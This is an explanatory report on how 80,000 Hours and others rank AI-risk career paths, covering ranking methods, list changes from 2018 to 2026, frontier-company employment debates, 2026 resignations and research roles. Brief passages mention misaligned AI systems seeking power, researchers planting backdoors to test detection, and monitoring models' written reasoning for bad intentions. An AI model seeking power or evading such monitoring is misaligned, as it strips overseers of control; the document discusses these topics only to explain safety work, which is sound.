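# How career advisers rank the specialized paths for reducing AI risk

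## How the rankings are made and what they have said since 2018

A few organizations and individuals advise people who want careers reducing the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The best known is 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit named after the approximate number of working hours in a career. In 2018 it published a numbered list of ten "priority paths", the careers it most wanted readers to consider. Over the next seven years it added paths, redefined some and twice changed which one ranked first. In 2026 it stopped ranking the paths. Other advisers have their own lists, such as the table of jobs and required skills that the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes.

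80,000 Hours (2026) focuses on risks that could drive humanity extinct or permanently remove its ability to shape its future. It names AI systems that seek power against human wishes, small groups that use AI to concentrate power in their own hands, and engineered pandemics that AI makes easier to cause. It expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable mental work by 2040, a deliberately conservative date, and perhaps much sooner. The advice depends on these premises, so readers who think the danger is remote have little reason to accept any ranking of careers that address it. 80,000 Hours says it would change its activities if it came to think another problem was more pressing.

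80,000 Hours grew out of a student talk that Benjamin Todd and Will MacAskill gave in Oxford in early 2011 on how to choose a career that does good (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020, in *#71*, an episode of its podcast). A little over twenty people came, and about six of them later made large changes to their careers. By early 2026, the organization had 50 staff, according to its *Half-year update*. It runs a website, a podcast, a video channel and a job board, and advises people one to one. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which is also the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk. It writes for English-speaking students and professionals, mostly between 18 and 45, whom it considers unusually able and open to its way of thinking.

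Six of the paths on its lists are relevant to this report. Technical safety research, which includes engineering, aims to make AI systems behave as intended and not cause catastrophic harm. AI governance is work on the laws, policies, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Technical governance is the part of that work that requires technical skill, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, auditing companies and writing security standards. Information security protects important organizations against theft and tampering. Its main job in AI is to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

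Specialists in AI hardware use their knowledge of the chips that supply computing power, or "compute", to forecast AI progress or advise governments on matters such as export rules. People on the China path help Chinese companies and institutions make AI safe, or help Western and Chinese organizations understand each other. Communications covers journalism, books, video and public advocacy. It is the most loosely defined of the six paths, and 80,000 Hours has divided it differently from one list to the next.

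### From problems to paths

When 80,000 Hours revised its list in March 2022, it described a four-step procedure. The staff list the world's most pressing problems, identify the key bottlenecks to progress on each, look for careers that relieve those bottlenecks and that at least 30 people could pursue, and rank the careers by impact, assuming personal fit is constant.

In the first step, the staff compare problems by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how few people already work on them) and tractability (how much additional effort would help). 80,000 Hours judges that the stakes with AI are potentially existential. It estimates that a few thousand people work on the problem, compared with millions on conventional social issues. It also thinks additional effort can make a difference now, while laws, norms and institutions for AI are still taking shape.

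The same list also ranks careers that address other problems. The ten paths of 2018 included research on biological risks, the psychology of decision-making, and quantitative trading to earn money to donate. Information security later ranked fourth overall but third among the AI paths, because a path on preventing pandemics ranked third.

A key bottleneck is the resource or role whose shortage most limits progress. A change in the bottleneck can move a career up or down the rankings even if the work itself stays the same. In 2022, staff at 80,000 Hours reasoned that funding for their top problems had grown so much that the main shortage was now of people to found new projects. They added founding an organization to the list and moved "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate, to a lower category. Two years earlier, they had left nonprofit entrepreneurship off the list because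 they considered it particularly risky. Operations management, the running of an organization's internal systems, had dropped off the list when its shortage eased, but it returned in 2022 because young organizations were expanding fast.

The third step considers how many people can enter a career, since one open to only a handful makes poor general advice, however much good those few may do. In its 2020 post on ideas beyond the priority paths, 80,000 Hours wrote that public intellectuals can have a very large effect, but it could not recommend the career widely because few people would succeed and a clumsy advocate can do harm. It judged journalism in much the same way.

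Information security and AI hardware were missing in 2020 for a different reason. The staff had not studied them much, though they thought security might be as promising for many people as the priority paths. The 2020 post itself came from a quick canvass in which six advisers suggested careers, and any idea that came up twice and lay outside the existing paths was favored by default. A path's absence from a list from that period is therefore weak evidence that advisers thought poorly of it.

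The last step, which produces the order, is to hold personal fit constant. Personal fit is how well a given person would do in a path compared with others who might enter it. Holding it constant means imagining someone equally suited to every path and asking where that person would do the most good in expectation, meaning on average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. 80,000 Hours says it does not take such calculations literally, and its staff have described no formula for the ranking. For a time one person was in charge of the lists and revised them by starting from the previous list and considering what colleagues and outsiders thought. A research staff of two re-examined paths at irregular intervals, so a path could keep its place for years because nobody had looked at it again.

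The 2018 announcement from 80,000 Hours gave readers a longer version of the procedure. It told them to choose two to four problems, find the bottlenecks, find careers that relieve them, concentrate on the options that fit best, make their own numerical estimates of those options' impact, and then narrow the choice or start again. Readers therefore had to consider their own fit, which the ranking holds constant. In the episode Wiblin and colleagues recorded in November 2019, Todd said that a list of the best careers for everyone was "unfortunately not possible" and complained that people paid too much attention to the rankings, which he regarded as aids to brainstorming.

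### A worked example of fit

80,000 Hours told readers in September 2025 that their impact depends both on how valuable a path is in general and on how well it suits them. One simple way to combine the two is to multiply them:

impact = average value of the path × personal fit

Here a fit of 1 represents a typical entrant. The formula is a simplification, and the person and all the figures in the example below are invented.

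Suppose a typical entrant's year of work has an impact of 10 units in AI governance and 6 units in information security. A ranking that holds fit constant puts governance first. Dana has spent eight years defending a bank's network and writes policy memos slowly and badly. Compared with a typical entrant, she would be 0.5 times as effective in governance and 1.5 times as effective in security, and these multipliers are her fit for each path. Her expected impact is 10 × 0.5 = 5 units in governance and 6 × 1.5 = 9 units in security, so the lower-ranked path is much better for her.

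If governance is worth 10 units and security 6, security is the better choice for anyone whose fit for security is more than 10/6, or about 1.7, times their fit for governance. Dana's is 3 times as high, so Dana should choose security. If governance were worth 30 units, the ratio would have to be more than 5, and Dana should choose governance, since 30 × 0.5 = 15 is more than 6 × 1.5 = 9. Governance ranks above security in both cases, so a reader who knows only the order cannot tell which case is real. The lists from 2018 onward gave the order but not the differences in value, which readers following the 2018 procedure have to estimate themselves.

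Jobs within a path differ too. Suppose governance has five jobs worth 30, 8, 5, 4 and 3 units to a typical entrant, and security has five worth 12, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The averages are again 10 and 6, but the best security job is worth more than four of the five governance jobs. 80,000 Hours warned in its 2025 list that the best openings in a lower path will often be better than most openings in a higher one. This warning matters more if a few careers account for much of the total impact, which 80,000 Hours believes is often the case in the most important areas.

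Holding fit constant also hides how hard a path is to enter. Someone who would excel in a job but has a one-in-twenty chance of getting it faces a different choice from someone who already has an offer. 80,000 Hours ran into this problem early, with the first ranking it abandoned.

### The lists from 2014 to 2026

In February 2014 a popular post on the 80,000 Hours blog ranked every career its staff had considered. Front-office finance was fifth, medicine tenth and law fifteenth. The staff withdrew the ranking later that year, and *In which career can you make the most difference?* gives their reasons. They had known the precise order would not be robust, but had used it because they thought readers would find a ranking more engaging. On reflection they decided "in favor of clarity" and replaced the ranking with four groups: promising careers, promising but uncertain ones, very promising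 ones that were risky and extremely competitive, and everything else.

In the same update, the staff changed how they handled competition. They had previously compared careers for someone who could plausibly get into each, but now considered that baseline unclear and shifting. They began scoring the difficulty of entry separately and rated everything else on the assumption that the person had got in. They also planned to present the list as a source of ideas, because people using it in coaching and workshops mainly wanted to check that they had not missed an option.

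Numbered lists returned four years later, when 80,000 Hours published *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far* (2018) on August 12. On September 30, the organization shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose community tries to work out how to do the most good, in a post titled *These are the world’s highest impact career paths according to our research* (80000_Hours, 2018). AI policy was number 1, technical safety research number 2 and China specialists number 8.

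It is not certain that those numbers were ranks. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours called the ten paths ones it was "especially excited about" and pointed readers to a table of contents for the descriptions. It did not say that the first was better than the second. But a year later Todd spoke of "our particular ranking", and in 2022 the staff described technical safety research as moving to the top, ahead of AI policy, which implies that the earlier order meant something. The list was most likely in a loose order of enthusiasm, where it mattered somewhat that the two AI paths came first but very little which path was seventh and which was eighth.

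The table shows each path's position. A dash means that 80,000 Hours announced a change to the list without stating that path's position.

| List | Paths on it | Technical safety research | AI governance | Information security | AI hardware | China | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 10 | 2 | 1 | not listed | not listed | 8, as "China specialists" | not listed |
| March 2022 | 10 | 1 | below technical research | – | – | added as an AI path | – |
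| December 2023, in the order shown in April 2024 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | unranked |
| August 2024 | 11 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| September 2025 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | unranked |
| June 2026 | 24 | no rank | no rank; technical governance labeled "Key bottleneck" | no rank | no rank | no rank | no rank |

The row for December 2023 combines two records. The paths come from a question on the forecasting site Manifold, *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact*, which names the eleven paths on the list since that month but sorts them by the odds that each would still be listed at the end of 2025. The order comes from the 80,000 Hours website menu of April 2024, which showed ten of the eleven and left out nuclear weapons. If nuclear weapons ranked above the China path at the time, China was eighth, not seventh.

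Most of the changes in the table are at the top. Technical safety research overtook governance in 2022, when the staff saw rising demand for engineers, and fell back behind it in August 2024, when they saw new openings in policy. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) announced the second change but added that technical research would still easily be many people's best option, and that the boundary between the fields was blurry, since some kinds of work could fit in either.

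The second qualification affects how to interpret the swap. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities might count as either a technical researcher or a governance specialist, and moving such people between the two categories changes the average value of both. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* says that research in that field takes many of the same skills as safety research. For someone with those skills, the top two paths may include nearly the same jobs.

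The China path seems to have risen from eighth to sixth, but its definition changed along the way. 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* describes the original specialist as someone who might work on AI strategy, work on a government's China policy or advise Western groups, across several global problems. In 2022 the staff put a narrower path, on AI safety and governance in China, among the ten and moved the broad one to a lower category. The latest rise, between April 2024 and September 2025, does not necessarily reflect a new opinion of China work, because the path for building the effective altruism community fell from sixth to eighth, which moved the China and grantmaking paths below it up one place each.

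Information security and hardware had not been examined in 2020, but both were on the list by the end of 2023 and then kept the same places. Communications was never ranked. Journalism was among the "more promising paths" outside the top list in 2024, and 80,000 Hours put building a platform and spreading important ideas in an explicitly unranked section in 2025.

### The "Key bottleneck" label

By June 2026 the paths were no longer ranked. 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* lists 24 paths and tells readers to start with a broad list and then choose by personal fit. Six of the 24 are labeled "Key bottleneck": AI safety fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and funding other people to work on the problem), grantmaking, pandemic prevention, US electoral politics, scaling organizations, and technical governance. Technical safety research, which was first or second on every earlier list in the table,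 has no label, and neither do security, hardware, China or any of the communications paths.

Within both the labeled and unlabeled groups, the page lists paths with a finished guide first, then those whose guide was still to come, each in alphabetical order. The order therefore implies no further ranking, and AI hardware comes first among the unlabeled paths because its name begins with A.

The entries changed along with the format. Governance was a single entry in 2025 and is now split into technical governance, policy research, policy work in the US government, congressional staffing and diplomacy, with electoral politics and advocacy as related entries. Communications has become journalism, public thought leadership and, in part, AI safety advocacy. The label on technical governance therefore does not apply to governance as a whole, and the page does not show whether the old path would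 still have come first.

80,000 Hours did not define the label on the page, and it does not seem to have explained elsewhere why it gave up the order. In its update on the second half of 2025, it mentioned a visual redesign of the site but not the ranks. Its reviews of the labeled paths come closest to an explanation. In the technical governance review, it reports far more open roles than people qualified to fill them. In the review of scaling organizations, which covers senior managers and operations staff, it cites two surveys of AI safety employers, one of its own and one by a grantmaker. Both found that employers struggled most to fill these posts, and experts its staff interviewed agreed.

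If the label indicates a shortage, it marks only where suitable people are currently hardest to find. The ranks were estimates of where an equally suited person would do the most good, and scarcity was one factor in them. Technical safety research could lack the label because more qualified people apply, and still be as valuable per person as any other path on the page. Such a label also goes out of date quickly, as operations management's moves in and out of the rankings had already shown.

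Between June and August, 80,000 Hours published the missing reviews of technical governance, scaling organizations, policy research and policy work in the US government. The site's menu listed six "AI-focused career paths" in April 2026 and nine by November 9, after the addition of macrostrategy research (the study of how AI will transform the world and what to prioritize), advocacy and grantmaking. The menu has no numbers or bottleneck labels. AI governance is still listed first and technical safety research second, as in August 2024.

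## Technical safety research and where to do it

Technical safety research came first or second on every list that 80,000 Hours ranked. In its 2023 review of the path, 80,000 Hours argued that the worst outcomes from AI would come largely from misaligned systems, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Such a system might carry out plans to take power from people. A law can forbid companies to release such a system, but researchers still have to work out how to detect misalignment and build systems without it.

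Once one group publishes a solution of this kind, such as a training method or a test, other developers can use it, so a small team can affect models built elsewhere. According to the 2023 review, this requires that the safer system stay about as useful as its less safe rivals, because companies will not adopt it otherwise, and that the method keep working as models improve. 80,000 Hours called the problem moderately tractable but said it was highly uncertain about that.

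The other part of the case for technical safety research was that few people did it. In 2023, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worldwide were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, so one more person would have enlarged the field by about a third of one percent. That estimate is now out of date. A few thousand people work on AI risk as a whole, so the argument from neglect is weaker than it was when the path first rose to the top of the rankings.

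In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved governance above technical safety research in its ranking, arguing that even a technical breakthrough against misalignment would probably need rules to make sure every company used it.

### What empirical researchers do

Most jobs on this path are in empirical research, which involves running experiments on existing models. Fewer are in theoretical research, such as proving theorems about how future systems might behave.

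Some empirical researchers try to train models to do what people want. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and researchers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. The method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, so researchers in "scalable oversight" look for ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot check unaided.

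Others study models that have finished training. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal computations to find out what produces its behavior. Some researchers plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, and then test whether a method can find or remove it. Evaluators test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer systems. Much relevant university research is not labeled "safety," and 80,000 Hours told readers not to pass over it for that reason.

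People in the field disagree strongly about which of these approaches help, and 80,000 Hours advised newcomers to be unsure even of their own research agenda. A high rank for the path averages over projects that some experts consider essential and others consider useless or harmful, so which project someone works on may matter as much as whether they choose this path.

### Employers

The largest frontier AI companies all have safety teams. In 2023, 80,000 Hours recommended Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to people who want to learn empirical research on the job, but warned that they could do harm there. Company researchers get stronger models, more compute and more experimental infrastructure than outsiders do.

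Among the nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous capabilities, while Redwood Research and FAR AI study ways to make them safer. Some newer nonprofits are well funded. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving recently gave $160 million to Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new research center. Universities with relevant groups include MIT, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, New York University and Berkeley. The main government employers are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which struggle to recruit because they cannot match company salaries.

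The 2023 review cited median pay of $222,000 for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020. According to the review, pay was likely to be higher than that at leading AI companies, competitive at nonprofits and lower at universities. Company staff usually receive equity too, which matters in the dispute over whether to work there.

### Mentors, managers and access

Technical safety research requires a quantitative background and, for most jobs, strong programming skills. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptional people move into it from other quantitative fields in under a year, but warns that others may need several years of preparation. A doctorate, the usual preparation for leading a research team, takes four to six years.

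Training does not guarantee a job. In late 2025, MATS, which runs research fellowships in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so an organization with money for ten more hires may be able to absorb only two or three. It then picks people who need almost no supervision, and as proof it looks for a recommendation from a researcher it trusts. Beginners who have never worked with such a researcher have trouble getting that recommendation, which is why fellowships have become an important way into the field. Some larger organizations instead had people free to supervise but internal limits on headcount.

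AI is making entry harder. Interviewees told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. MATS calls its findings a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also has an interest in the result, because it asks donors to fund the fellowships that its findings favor.

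Access to models is a separate constraint. At the frontier companies, some staff test new safety ideas and others build them into products. The second group has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS, nobody outside the companies can study this second kind of work, and companies fill most of these jobs with engineers they already employ.

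These findings help explain why technical safety research has no "Key bottleneck" label on the 2026 list. The path has many junior researchers but few senior ones, and a single label cannot reflect both. In its review of fieldbuilding, 80,000 Hours observed that many qualified people choose direct work, so promising fieldbuilding jobs are hard to fill. Benjamin Todd made a similar point in a 2026 conversation with Zershaaneh Qureshi, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that more technical researchers "would still be great", but that organizations often named operations and communications as their biggest shortages.

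The missing label therefore does not mean that the research is less valuable. One more junior applicant may not relieve a shortage, but an experienced researcher who can manage a team relieves a serious one, and would also fit the labeled path for scaling organizations.

### Whether to work at a frontier AI company

The companies with the best access to models are also building the systems that safety researchers fear. The staff of 80,000 Hours rewrote *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) in August 2024 after three surveys of experts, and its recommendation is "it's complicated". Koehler (2024) posted the new version on the Effective Altruism Forum and explained that events since the first version had made the staff more concerned about these jobs.

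In its August 2024 position, 80,000 Hours judged that some roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as alignment research, securing model weights and designing release policies, are probably among the highest-impact jobs anywhere. It thought the great majority of other jobs, from model design to sales and human resources, mainly speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. It advised readers to avoid those jobs unless they felt sure the company was a force for good.

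Critics reply that the two groups of jobs are hard to separate, because safety work can help a company sell its products. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as a way to make models do what people want and also made them more valuable to customers. 80,000 Hours accepted that the technique had arguably sped up the field and so left less time for other safety work, but guessed that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance.

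Whether that guess is right depends on how much a month of preparation reduces risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new technique would by itself lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point but would also bring dangerous systems forward by three months. If each lost month adds 0.2 points of risk, the earlier arrival adds 0.6 points and the technique still helps. If each lost month adds 0.5 points, the earlier arrival adds 1.5 points and the world would be safer without the technique. Researchers who agree about how well a method works can therefore still disagree about whether anyone should develop it.

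80,000 Hours gave several reasons why speeding up AI progress might do less harm than it seems. Progress now could make later progress less sudden, because the world's supply of chips keeps growing and a later breakthrough could immediately run on many more of them. An unusually careful company might also do good by staying ahead of careless ones. That second argument holds only if the company can be trusted, and 80,000 Hours listed reasons to doubt OpenAI. Several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, left in the spring of 2024. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its compute and reportedly did not deliver it. The episode also weakens the case for joining a company to use its computers, since researchers can use them only if managers allow it.

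Another defense of these jobs, that someone else would do the work anyway, did not persuade 80,000 Hours. A company that makes an offer expects the candidate to do better than the next in line, so a person who accepts harmful work probably speeds it up. The same reasoning supports taking a good safety job, because the next candidate would probably do it less well. Anyone who discounts a job's harm because others would do it must also discount its benefits.

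One anonymous expert told 80,000 Hours that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would hardly change the speed of progress. But that researcher could learn a great deal at a company and later lead safety work. 80,000 Hours did not reject this argument outright, but was wary of it because people can use it to excuse almost anything. It generally advised against work whose main effect is to speed up progress.

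A job can also shift a person's views toward those of their colleagues, and equity that pays out over several years makes leaving expensive. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it. 80,000 Hours told people who joined a company to keep friends and savings outside it and to be ready to quit.

80,000 Hours discloses a conflict of interest here. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

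### The resignations and appeals of autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also urged other staff to rethink their work. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and its *Scoop* (2026) reports that the post drew more than 115 million views within a day.

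A commentator in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had produced no emails, specific incidents or proposals. The complaint is fair but limited. Giving up the equity showed that Coxon meant what he said, but it is not evidence of what the companies did.

Before resigning, Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. 80,000 Hours had already judged in 2024 that scaling up models in this way probably contributes most to dangerous acceleration. His resignation is therefore consistent with existing career advice, but it does not settle whether safety researchers should leave.

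Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned, and he explained his move to METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He doubted that governments would restrain companies whose most advanced work nobody outside can see, and he thought METR could show that independent checks are possible. He wanted companies to report safety incidents and near-misses, and to let outsiders assess whether they meet minimum standards. Safety work inside Anthropic could still have value under his argument, which requires only that outside scrutiny be the scarcer contribution.

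On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter to company researchers in the newsletter Transformer, titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to in order to keep doing work he loved. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that safety efforts were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model.

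Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. The money makes his advice more practical, because people who leave need somewhere else to work, but it also gives him a stake in their leaving. In his letter, he doesn't compare what a typical safety researcher achieves at a company with what the same person would achieve at LawZero, and a reader deciding between them would need that comparison.

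The same autumn, Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, made a less drastic request. He urged all staff at AI companies to reassess whether their current role was their best opportunity and, if it wasn't, to move, even if only to another role in the same company. He considered this urgent because many technical staff, including Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, believed that AI systems might be able to take over AI research entirely as early as 2027, or if not then, in 2028 or 2029.

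Wiblin listed eight changes in the situation. Some affect which safety projects are worth doing. Researchers can now watch for bad intentions by reading a model's written reasoning, but he expected this to stop working unless companies make a large effort to preserve it. He thought safety tests needed far more credibility because they were misleading the public. He also saw little use in patching the visible signs of deep problems that nobody was solving, so the case for safety work that also helps a company release products applies to fewer projects. The other changes concern the companies' direction. He thought that helping to advance capabilities was worse than before and that purely commercial work needed less help than ever. He called slowing frontier AI development "unambiguously necessary", warned that staff were running out of time to organize, and pointed to new opportunities outside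 the companies.

In its 2024 advice, 80,000 Hours described the skills and connections gained from a company job as among the best available, and sometimes more valuable to a beginner than the job's direct effect. If Wiblin is right about the timing, this is now a weaker reason to take such a job, though it was one of the main ones. Someone who joins in 2027 to prepare for important work in 2035 may find that the important decisions have already been made.

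People who stay may be just as worried as those who leave. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who had managed Benton at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, said that concern tends to rise with seniority. Some people also join AI companies from elsewhere in the field. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described giving up a job at the field's largest funder to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

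Much of the public case for staying comes from people who left. Benton reported that former colleagues felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Coxon's colleagues sounded more resigned. In a Time interview that Bengio quoted, he said they had accepted that the race would go on and tried to make their own work as safe as they could.

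The worry about less conscientious replacements is strongest for jobs that require judgment and authority, such as deciding whether a model is safe to release. It is weaker for a junior researcher if an equally concerned applicant would continue the same project. The worry also assumes that conscientious staff can act on their concerns. In a later piece, Wiblin called for more employees to press their companies openly from inside and argued that competition for talent gives them leverage. But he also reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers on evidence he considered weak or nonexistent, and that Google DeepMind had staff sign contracts that bar them for life from criticizing Google. An applicant who plans to raise concerns from inside a company therefore has reason to check the contract for such terms before signing.

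## Research engineers and research scientists

Technical safety teams hire for two main jobs. Research scientists mainly choose questions, design studies and interpret the results, while research engineers mainly build the software, run the experiments and work out why they fail. Since 2017, advisers have changed their minds about how much training each job takes and which kind of person the field lacks.

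### One experiment, from question to result

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model that learns to admit mistakes in code will also admit mistakes in medical advice. Many experiments on large models go through similar steps.

The scientist starts by making the question measurable. One design trains two copies of the same model, one on examples of programmers admitting errors and the other on ordinary programming examples. The team then shows each copy medical answers it got wrong and counts how often it admits the error. The second copy is needed because any extra training might change a model's behavior. The scientist also decides in advance how large a difference between the copies' rates would count as a yes.

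The engineer makes the study possible. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the engineer splits it across many. The engineer also writes the code that feeds the model its examples, saves its progress in case a machine fails, and builds the test that scores its answers. Before the expensive run, the engineer does quick checks. Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain in 2018, would first check whether a model could memorize its training data, because a model that can't has a more basic fault.

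Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, then an engineer on OpenAI's safety team, described this side of the work to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *PhD or programming?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Debugging takes up much of the time, since faulty machine learning code often runs to the end but gives worse results. Ziegler and a housemate once spent a week on a single bug while reproducing a published algorithm. One function was silently failing to pass back the signal that the model learns from. They found the bug when they turned one setting up to its maximum and nothing changed. They still couldn't match OpenAI's results until they copied small details of how OpenAI had prepared the images, which mattered more than the bugs they had fixed.

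Suppose that in the invented study, the first copy admits 40% of its medical errors and the second admits 25%. The scientist now has to rule out dull explanations. Perhaps the first copy has only learned to apologize and will also "admit" errors in correct answers. The team needs another test to find out, though an engineer who has read a few hundred of the outputs may have noticed this already. The two jobs overlap here. The engineer's technical choices can produce or hide a result, and a scientist who doesn't understand them can mistake a quirk of the software for a discovery.

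Ziegler spent about ten hours a day in the office, mostly writing code, starting experiments and adjusting the code after seeing the results. He found that he made better technical choices when he understood what the research was for, and he hoped to move toward pursuing his own ideas.

In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours distinguished researchers by seniority as well as job title. Research leads propose projects and manage a team, while contributors carry the projects out. 80,000 Hours thought that leads probably had more impact in general, but that personal fit mattered more than which role a person chose.

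### The doctorate and the quicker route

In 2017 the standard way into the field was a PhD in machine learning, and 80,000 Hours published a career review of those degrees that June. By November 2018 Wiblin thought the PhD path was clear and well covered, but that people knew much less about how to reach a useful research role without finishing a PhD.

Ziegler left a doctorate at Stanford and asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what he should learn. In early 2018 he and his housemate spent about six weeks working full time through a list of papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. They read 20 to 30 papers, spending roughly two hours on each, and wrote their own versions of a handful of the algorithms, which took 2 to 10 days each. Ziegler then got the job at OpenAI. Olsson left her doctorate at New York University after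 three years. She had already done trial work for OpenAI in her afternoons and evenings.

Olsson set out the method in 80,000 Hours' guide *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). She wrote that some engineering jobs required a technical degree or something comparable, an interest in safety, and enough skill to pass a software interview at Google, but no experience of machine learning. Other jobs involved implementing and debugging learning algorithms, and she expected a software engineer to need at least 200 hours of focused practice to prepare for them. She advised readers to pick a subfield that a particular team worked on, reproduce its basic algorithms, and ask the team for comments on the plan. She said they didn't need to read everything or invent anything new.

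Olsson guessed that most software developers could make the switch. The evidence for this was thin, because an interview with two guests who had both succeeded isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Both guests acknowledged this. Olsson said luck had played a huge part, since OpenAI happened to be hiring people with her skills in the year she left her doctorate. Ziegler had a computer science degree from MIT, some research experience and the means to spend a couple of months preparing.

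Neither of them dismissed the PhD. Olsson compared it to a hackerspace, a shared workshop that is useful to people who arrive with a project and frustrating for those who don't. She also thought only some safety problems were ready for engineers. A competent engineer could start at once on problems where researchers agreed on the questions and methods, such as studying tiny changes to an image that make a model misidentify it. Other problems had no agreed method yet, so a software engineer would have had nothing definite to build.

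By 2023, 80,000 Hours was telling readers that most jobs in the field don't require a PhD. A PhD's main benefit was practice in setting a research agenda, but contributors could also work their way up to leading research without one, and at some large companies the boundary between contributing and leading had blurred. Good PhD programs were also hard to get into. Applicants probably needed a few publications and references from academics, and might have to spend a year or two as a research assistant to get them.

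80,000 Hours expected a student's fit with a particular doctoral program to matter more than the delay from doing a doctorate. The usual objection to a doctorate was that AI might transform society before the student graduated. 80,000 Hours then thought such a transformation was plausible by the end of the 2030s, but it did not find the objection decisive, because students can do useful research during the degree, people spend the first years of any career learning the basics, and anyone who learns that time is short can drop out.

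### The 2021 case for engineers

In November 2021, Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, published *AI safety needs great engineers* (Jones, 2021). He wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and that several other safety organizations had told him the same about theirs.

His explanation was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released the year before. Until then, safety researchers could mostly only predict what might go wrong with powerful systems. GPT-3 was not one of the systems they feared, but it might already have some of the same faults, so they could start experimenting. Those experiments ran on custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage projects of that size.

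Jones also argued that the old division of labor, in which researchers write a rough prototype and engineers clean it up, was disappearing. With large models, even the prototype requires serious engineering. Anthropic made no firm distinction between researchers and engineers, and he saw the boundary fading at every industrial lab he knew. He worried that good engineers, put off by the old arrangement, applied for research positions instead and did badly because employers judged them on the wrong things.

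He said that anyone who could write a substantial improvement to a major machine learning library, or could do so after a month or two of work, should apply to safety teams right away.

The replies showed that many people wanted to do this work in 2021, and that the shortage was of people who already met a very high standard and could move. A self-taught programmer had spent four frustrating years trying to enter the field. Another reader quoted a message from Redwood Research, which had received 500 applications for a training course, raised the number of places from 20 to 30, and still turned away many people it considered promising. Others couldn't apply to Anthropic because it required people to work in person.

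In early 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and that people could enter with less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. In a new review of software engineering, it also explained why one engineer could be worth so much. A single experiment on a very large model can cost millions of dollars, so small gains in efficiency save a lot of money. Chris Olah, a cofounder of Anthropic, had argued that a systems researcher there could easily raise efficiency by at least 10%. At that rate, a hypothetical company that runs ten experiments a year at $2 million each would save $2 million a year.

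The experts 80,000 Hours consulted expected engineering to remain a key bottleneck for many years. Several of the 13 people it thanked for discussions, including Jones, worked at Anthropic, so much of this evidence came from employees of one company that was trying to hire.

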